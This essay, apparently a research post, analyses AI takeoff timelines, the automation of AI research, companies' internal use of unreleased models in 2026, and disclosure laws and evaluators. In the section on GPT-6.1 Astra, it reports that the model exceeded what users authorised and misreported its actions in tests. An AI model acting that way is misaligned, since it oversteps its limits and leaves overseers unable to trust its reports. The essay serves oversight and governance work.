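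Davidson reran the model with a median training requirement of about 10^31, a hundred thousand times smaller than before. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years for economic tasks, but only from 4.3 to 3.7 years for research tasks. The choice of starting point therefore matters more if AGI is easier to build than he thought, because the research takeoff is then about twice as long as the economic one, rather than one and a half times as long.

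The distance from 20% to 100% is just as uncertain. Davidson's best guess of 10,000-fold combines evidence from animal brains, human IQ and AI benchmarks, and he considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The reviewer argued that several of these comparisons give only a minimum, because AI can be far better at one kind of work than another, and that averaging them therefore underestimates the distance. A larger distance would mean a longer takeoff, whereas the reviewer's other main criticism implies a shorter one.

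Results also vary slightly between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AGI, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in Davidson's summary. The tables are a weak basis for predicting a date and are most useful for showing how changing one assumption affects the results.

For a given difficulty of building AGI, AI that becomes useful earlier makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because it helps with the remaining research. This relationship would hold even with quite different numbers. A long takeoff on the research clock is therefore no reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

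### Gradual research and a sudden economy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for gradual change in 2018. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At the recent rate of growth, it doubles about every 20 years.

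Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous but replies that it can still be very fast. A slightly worse AI might come a year before a better one, or only a second before. In his model, a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling begins in 74% of runs with the higher training requirement and 49% with the lower one. The model assumes that organisations use AI as soon as they can, so actual growth would probably speed up later than it does in the model.

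Expensive inference makes the first part of Christiano's argument more plausible, because the same model can perform better on a larger budget. But it weakens the second part. If only AI companies can afford the larger budget, the slightly worse AI might transform their research while hardly affecting world output.

Daniel Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes how AI companies could automate their own research piece by piece before turning to other industries. By then, their models may be good enough to take over the work in those industries quickly.

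Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also argues that partly automating a job is difficult, because its tasks depend on one another and firms usually need decades to reorganise the work. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to 100% within a few years, most firms won't have time to reorganise for partial automation. AI that can do part of an accountant's job with little reorganisation may then arrive only shortly before AI that can do all of it.

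He still expects AI to affect the economy more slowly than this suggests. If AI does what its developers intend, he thinks its use will grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years, compared with about three years for its ability to do them. Workers and firms facing replacement will try to block it, and people will hesitate to let AI make important decisions. He expects fewer such delays in AI research. Paleka's sudden change is therefore more likely in what AI could do for other industries than in how much they use it.

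Davidson also describes how the delays could end suddenly. AI companies may keep improving their models until further research brings little benefit, and then have a strong incentive to sell them. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it became able to disempower humanity. He called this number especially unreliable.

Ord expects the first human-level systems to have less impact if they are expensive to run, because there will be fewer copies of them. Davidson's assumptions imply that chips that can train AGI can immediately run 10 trillion copies of it. If each copy needed a million times as much computing power, the same chips could run 10 million, which is plenty for AI research but equal to less than 1% of the world's workforce.

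High prices would also spread the effects over time. Suppose the first human-level system costs $1,000 an hour and the price falls tenfold a year. An AI company might use it immediately for the work of its scarcest researchers. The price would fall to an engineer's $120 an hour after 11 months and an office worker's $50 after about 16. A system that was cheap from the start would be affordable for all three kinds of work on the same day. The expensive system can still make takeoff start earlier, because the company doesn't have to wait until human-level AI is cheap.

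### Whether research has to come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from broad automation, not from research. They also doubted that research would be automated first, because a researcher's job includes many kinds of work, and AI that could do all of them could probably do a large share of other jobs too.

Davidson's report supports the first part of their argument. Doubling the labour and equipment used to produce goods and services doubles output straight away. Doubling the work done on research in general only doubles the rate of discovery, and it may take many years for that to double output. He therefore expects that AI will at first affect the economy more through production than through general research. AI research differs because it produces better AI, which can then do more production and more research.

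The second part is harder to settle. The reviewer lists reasons AI research might be automated early: programs can check much of the code, benchmarks measure progress, and little of the work is physical. But research also takes deep understanding and creativity. The answer could differ by task, with AI taking over coding and monitoring early and the choice of research directions late.

In that case, research could reach 20% before the economy does and 100% after it. If it reaches 20% a year early and 100% a year late, the same formula gives a four-year research takeoff alongside a two-year economic takeoff. Erdil and Barnett could be right that broad automation doesn't have to wait for research, even though research started earlier.

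Growth models also differ in how they treat investment. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of economic tasks, and that spending then grows at rates he estimated from earlier booms. He calls these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, calculates how much it would be worth investing in AI as automation proceeds. This makes GATE better suited to studying whether expected profits justify a large early investment. But it treats the economy as if one investor made the decisions, so it can't represent an AI company paying ten times as much for a task as another firm.

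The AI Futures Model, by contrast, represents AI research in detail, from an Automated Coder to AI with research taste. Its milestones are useful for timing the research takeoff, but the Automated Coder milestone does not mark the automation of 20% of the economy. Comparing takeoff lengths from the two kinds of model without adjusting for this difference would repeat the mistake in the invented history.

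### An earlier start, a faster passage or a late count

These results are easy to confuse, as three changes to one history show. In the baseline, AI can automate 20% of research tasks in 2030, 20% of economic tasks in 2031, and all tasks of both kinds in 2034. All dates here and in the table are in January.

| History | 20% of research | 20% of the economy | 100% of both | Research takeoff | Economic takeoff |
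|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Earlier start | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Faster passage | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 3 years | 2 years |
| Late count | 2030 | 2033 | 2034 | 4 years | 1 year |

Takeoff could start earlier if companies paid for expensive agents that did a lot of research work but barely affected the pace of progress. It would begin a year sooner and end on the same date, so it would be longer when measured from the automation of research. If agents instead made takeoff faster, it would end a year sooner.

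In the late count, AI remains too expensive for ordinary employers until 2033, perhaps because AI companies keep most of the chips for research. The economic takeoff shrinks from three years to one, more than in the faster passage, but full automation arrives no sooner than in the baseline. A short economic takeoff is therefore weak evidence that early automation sped anything up. Judging whether it did also requires the date when research reached 20%.

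One company may already have reached that date. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. As a rough check, the estimate drawn from METR's figures is that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formulas for the smallest and largest gains in Davidson's model, that speed-up would mean AI had taken over between 16% and 41% of research tasks.

The agreement could be a coincidence. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, while Davidson's 20% requires AI that could replace them. AI that only assists people can also speed up many tasks without taking over any of them.

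By the economic measure, takeoff has probably not started. Davidson estimates that people earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $46 billion, less than half of 1% of that amount. Revenue understates what AI could do, since customers pay less than the work is worth to them and many potential customers have not adopted it yet. But even if several companies earned as much and their customers gained ten times what they paid, the total would still be well short of $10 trillion.

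## Whether outsiders would see it happening

AI may already be doing a fifth of the research at one company, but this doesn't show up in economic statistics. Even replacing everyone at the leading AI companies would barely change those statistics. About 10,000 people work there, and if they all received OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year in stock, they would earn roughly $15 billion a year, or 0.03% of the world's pay.

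Outsiders therefore have to look for other signs, and they could miss three things. A company could be using a model nobody else knows about, running a known model on a bigger budget than any outside tester pays for, or speeding up its research without anyone else being able to measure it.

Participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration is possible and worth preparing for, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is. Toner and colleagues call automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". They also expect faster research to widen the gap between the models AI companies use themselves and the ones they sell, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

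### Models that only the company can use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report argues that competition could lead companies to release less. A model that does AI research helps the leading company extend its lead, so the company may prefer to keep the model to itself. Some models might only ever be used internally.

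In 2026, several models spent weeks or months inside a company before customers could use them.

| Model | Earliest known use inside the company | First official account | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July or earlier | About 1 August | From 3 September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | September | No date given in October |
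| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | 28 September | Planned for October, then shelved |

The Mythos dates are the clearest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could use an early version from 24 February, after an alignment review (a check for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions). Anthropic published the card on 7 April, 42 days later. Staff used the model heavily in that time. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post, reproduces a passage from the card that describes quite broad use, often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

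Anthropic then restricted the model to partners working on defensive security. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz describes the model as the first since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public entirely, because attackers could have used it to find unknown flaws in almost any important software. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Most customers therefore waited about three and a half months for something comparable to what Anthropic's staff had in February.

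The best evidence for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's record of its computing, which includes Astra-class models from 20 July, 45 days before the release began. Outsiders heard about the model during that period, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version.

OpenAI has repeatedly announced mathematical results from models that nobody else could use. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company claimed that an internal model had settled more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The largest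 release came on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI is working to release the model that produced them but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The manuscripts are strong evidence of an unusually capable model, though not every result will prove correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and about 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable version. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions results from an unreleased research version of Claude.

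GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had planned to sell it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that misses that bar might still be acceptable for internal use. OpenAI kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

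Anthropic and OpenAI said they held back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, so these cases don't confirm the prediction by Stix and colleagues that companies will keep models to themselves for competitive advantage. They do show that a company can spend several months using a much better model than its customers have and still make money.

A six-week delay would matter more if research sped up. At 1.9 times the usual pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company would make about eleven weeks' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the usual pace, it would make more than a year's worth.

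### Budgets that outsiders don't test

Outsiders can underestimate a model even when they have access to it, because they may spend less on running it than an AI company would. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI limited each attempt to $300. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI used a large swarm of agents, and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, for the Navier–Stokes result it claimed in September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

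The earlier formula for falling prices gives a rough estimate of how long such a gap could last. With a $300 limit and prices falling tenfold a year, testers could afford a $2,000 result after about ten months, a $100,000 result after two and a half years, and a $3 million result after four years. They can shorten the wait by raising their limit, as Epoch AI did when it spent more than $220,000 on the Erdős problems. Anyone with enough money can do this for a released model, so high spending conceals less than withholding the model does.

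Published successes are also hard to interpret without the failures. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten August results at roughly $2,000 in tokens. The wording Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* suggests that this was the total, but Willison reads it as the limit for each problem. He also points out that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it spent that much on and failed to solve. If it spent $2,000 on every problem and failed to solve 90 others, the average cost per solution was $20,000.

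The October release was more informative. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing use. OpenAI reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It withheld the model's name and the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so outsiders mainly lacked the model, and a larger budget would have helped them little.

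OpenAI used an unreleased model with heavy inference to get the gold-medal score it announced at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and it didn't disclose the cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The same article reports that the released version of o3 did worse on ARC-AGI than the preview version. A published score can therefore be higher than what customers will get, but lower than what the company could reach by spending more.

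### The pace of research

Outsiders could know about every model and still not know how fast research was moving, because it takes several models to establish a trend.

Suppose leading models normally gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and individual scores vary by 4 points around the trend. If the pace doubles, the extra gain takes about three and a half months to exceed that variation. If models are also released six weeks after internal use begins, the total delay is about five months. A 1.3-fold acceleration, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, would take almost a year to stand out even without a release delay.

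METR had access to unreleased models, and including them raised its estimate for Anthropic. The company had finished the first of these models as early as July, but METR's report came out on 5 November, so outsiders may have learned of it up to four months late.

Even good data might not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary evidence. If agents take over more tasks, a sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. If agents get stuck, someone who expects rapid progress can blame poor tools and say the company will soon fix them. A measure of finished research would be more useful here than another count of automated tasks.

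### What the usual indicators would miss

| Indicator | What it would miss | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Product releases | Models in use only inside the company | Six weeks to four months in 2026, longer if the company never releases the model |
| Benchmark scores at standard budgets | Results that need much heavier spending | Ten months for a $2,000 result, two and a half years for a $100,000 one |
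| Business adoption | Tasks that only AI companies can afford or have reorganised to use AI for | About one year from price alone, three years with slow adoption |
| Economic growth | Almost everything inside AI companies | Several years, until AI is in wide use |

The business adoption delays come from the earlier example of a tenfold price premium, and the economic growth delay comes from the "late count" history.

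Business adoption can also mislead in the other direction, since employers could quickly take up cheap agents for ordinary office work even if AI companies are doing nothing unusual. A survey of businesses would need to ask which tasks they had considered giving to agents but decided against because of the price.

### Why concealment would be difficult

AI companies need customers, and customers want the best model. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $127 million a day, so holding back a model that would raise sales by 10% would cost it more than $500 million over six weeks. The company could reduce this loss by selling a somewhat weaker model, since one well short of its best may still beat its competitors' models.

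Large data centres are also hard to hide, and Anthropic disclosed its huge commitments to buy computing in its prospectus. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips serve customers, train a model or run agents. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, so someone who could see only OpenAI's total computing use would have noticed almost no change.

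Thousands of people work at these companies, and some talk about their work. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, one employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments. Such accounts can reveal that AI is being used to automate research without showing how much it affects the pace. Legal protections for staff who speak out also tend to cover only reports of illegal conduct or safety problems, so they usually wouldn't protect a researcher who disclosed that projects now take half as long.

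Rivals can often reproduce a result once they know about it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Both followed a public release. If a company keeps its method and model to itself, competitors don't know what to copy and can't train on the model's answers. Epoch AI expects that using more of the best AI for research could widen a leading company's advantage, although in April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

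An AI company probably couldn't keep the automation of its research completely secret for long. Hiding the size of the speed-up for six months would be much easier, because the company would only have to leave a few numbers unpublished, rather than hide a building or silence its staff.

### Figures the companies choose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many such numbers, which is good evidence against a deliberate effort to hide automation. OpenAI also promised to keep reporting its progress, and within weeks it published its October figures on how often agents succeed alone. But it reserves the right to protect proprietary information, and the most useful figures are often the most commercially sensitive.

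Each company also defines its own measures. OpenAI reports spending and agent-workdays, while Anthropic reports the share of research that Claude leads, so nobody can use these figures to tell which company has automated more. A company could also redefine "leads" or change its sample of tasks, and its number might then rise or fall even if the work stayed the same.

Toner and colleagues add that companies may share information selectively to attract investors. Anthropic published its 26% figure 39 days before it filed its prospectus. A company seeking investment has more reason to publish a figure that is rising rapidly than one that is flat, though that doesn't make Anthropic's figure wrong.

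In its September post, OpenAI argued that all AI companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### What the law requires

Suppose an AI company spends $10 million a day running a new, unreleased model on research and finishes projects twice as fast. Existing laws would give regulators some information about this, but very little about the spending or the speed-up.

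*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that the texts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use. Every quarter, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they manage that risk, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company.

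Neither law defines "extensively", so the company in the example would have some freedom to decide when the duty began. The regulator would receive a summary without the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check it. The public would receive even less, because reports on individual models are due only when a company makes a model available to a third party.

The California and New York laws differ mainly in how regulators learn about a company or an accident. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York makes large developers register every two years, while California protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according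 to the legal news service Mondaq.

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think the Act's exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover research on commercial models, and that building a model into an internal system would usually bring the model under the Act. These readings are untested, and Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not apply to internal use outside the EU.

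The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can sign to show they comply with EU law, comes closest to addressing expensive inference. It lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can require a company to update its report on a model. But the company judges whether the change is important enough, and it must submit detailed reports only for models on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

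This is a particular problem for a company that makes many small changes. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, although the company classed every change as minor.

Another weakness of rules that depend on training compute is that heavier inference could undermine them, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. If a company gets a large improvement by running a model for longer, its training compute stays the same.

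Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts in early 2025 and found that most uses of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead limit "deploy" to outside access and add separate duties for internal use. Those duties concern catastrophic risk, so a company could comply with all of them without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

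Outside evaluators could check what a summary leaves out. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

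METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic is the closest thing to this that has since produced public results. METR published its report on 5 November. If the work ended then, it began in August, before Amodei's essay, so it isn't clear evidence that Anthropic has carried out the new commitment. The investigation does show what outsiders can achieve with access to staff and unreleased models, although Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. By contrast, OpenAI measured its October figures itself.

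An embedded evaluator would be more useful if it had the right to publish certain numbers even when the company objected. The company could still keep its training methods and experimental details confidential. Without such an agreement, outsiders have to trust both the evaluator's judgement and the company's decisions about what to redact.

### Disclosures that would reveal expensive automation

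Three numbers would make early automation through heavy spending much easier to detect.

Companies could report their internal inference spending every quarter, separately from training and experiments. The figure should include chip-hours as well as API prices, because unreleased models have no market price. It should also give the heaviest users' share. If the median researcher spends $2,400 a day and a few teams spend $1 million, readers can't tell from the median that the largest runs exist, and those matter most to this argument.

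AI companies could also report the cost per completed task, counting failed attempts and human checking, for tasks of different lengths. In the earlier example, a typical employer would pay at most $400 for an eight-hour task. If an AI company regularly paid $2,500 for such tasks, it would be automating work that others couldn't afford to automate. If it paid $50, its heavy use of AI would need another explanation. An evaluator would have to check a random sample of tasks, since the company could lower its average cost by including thousands of trivial ones.

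The interval between first internal use and release is the simplest of the three. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview already gives the starting date, and every company could do the same. A model that changes daily may have no obvious first day of use, so a rule could measure the interval from the day an internal model first beats the company's best public model by a fixed margin. The rule would also have to cover models that the company never releases, or the record would omit the longest delays.

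Companies don't have to publish all these numbers at once. Toner and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. They also warn that strict legal duties could backfire, because company lawyers might stop the informal sharing that some officials find useful. Stix and colleagues propose that a company write a system card before using a powerful model internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. In return, the company might get help with energy supplies or security.

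For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a document by 24 February. Anthropic published its risk report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April, the same day as the system card. A government agency with the earlier document would have had six more weeks to prepare, and it could have asked what Anthropic's staff were using the model for while only they had it.
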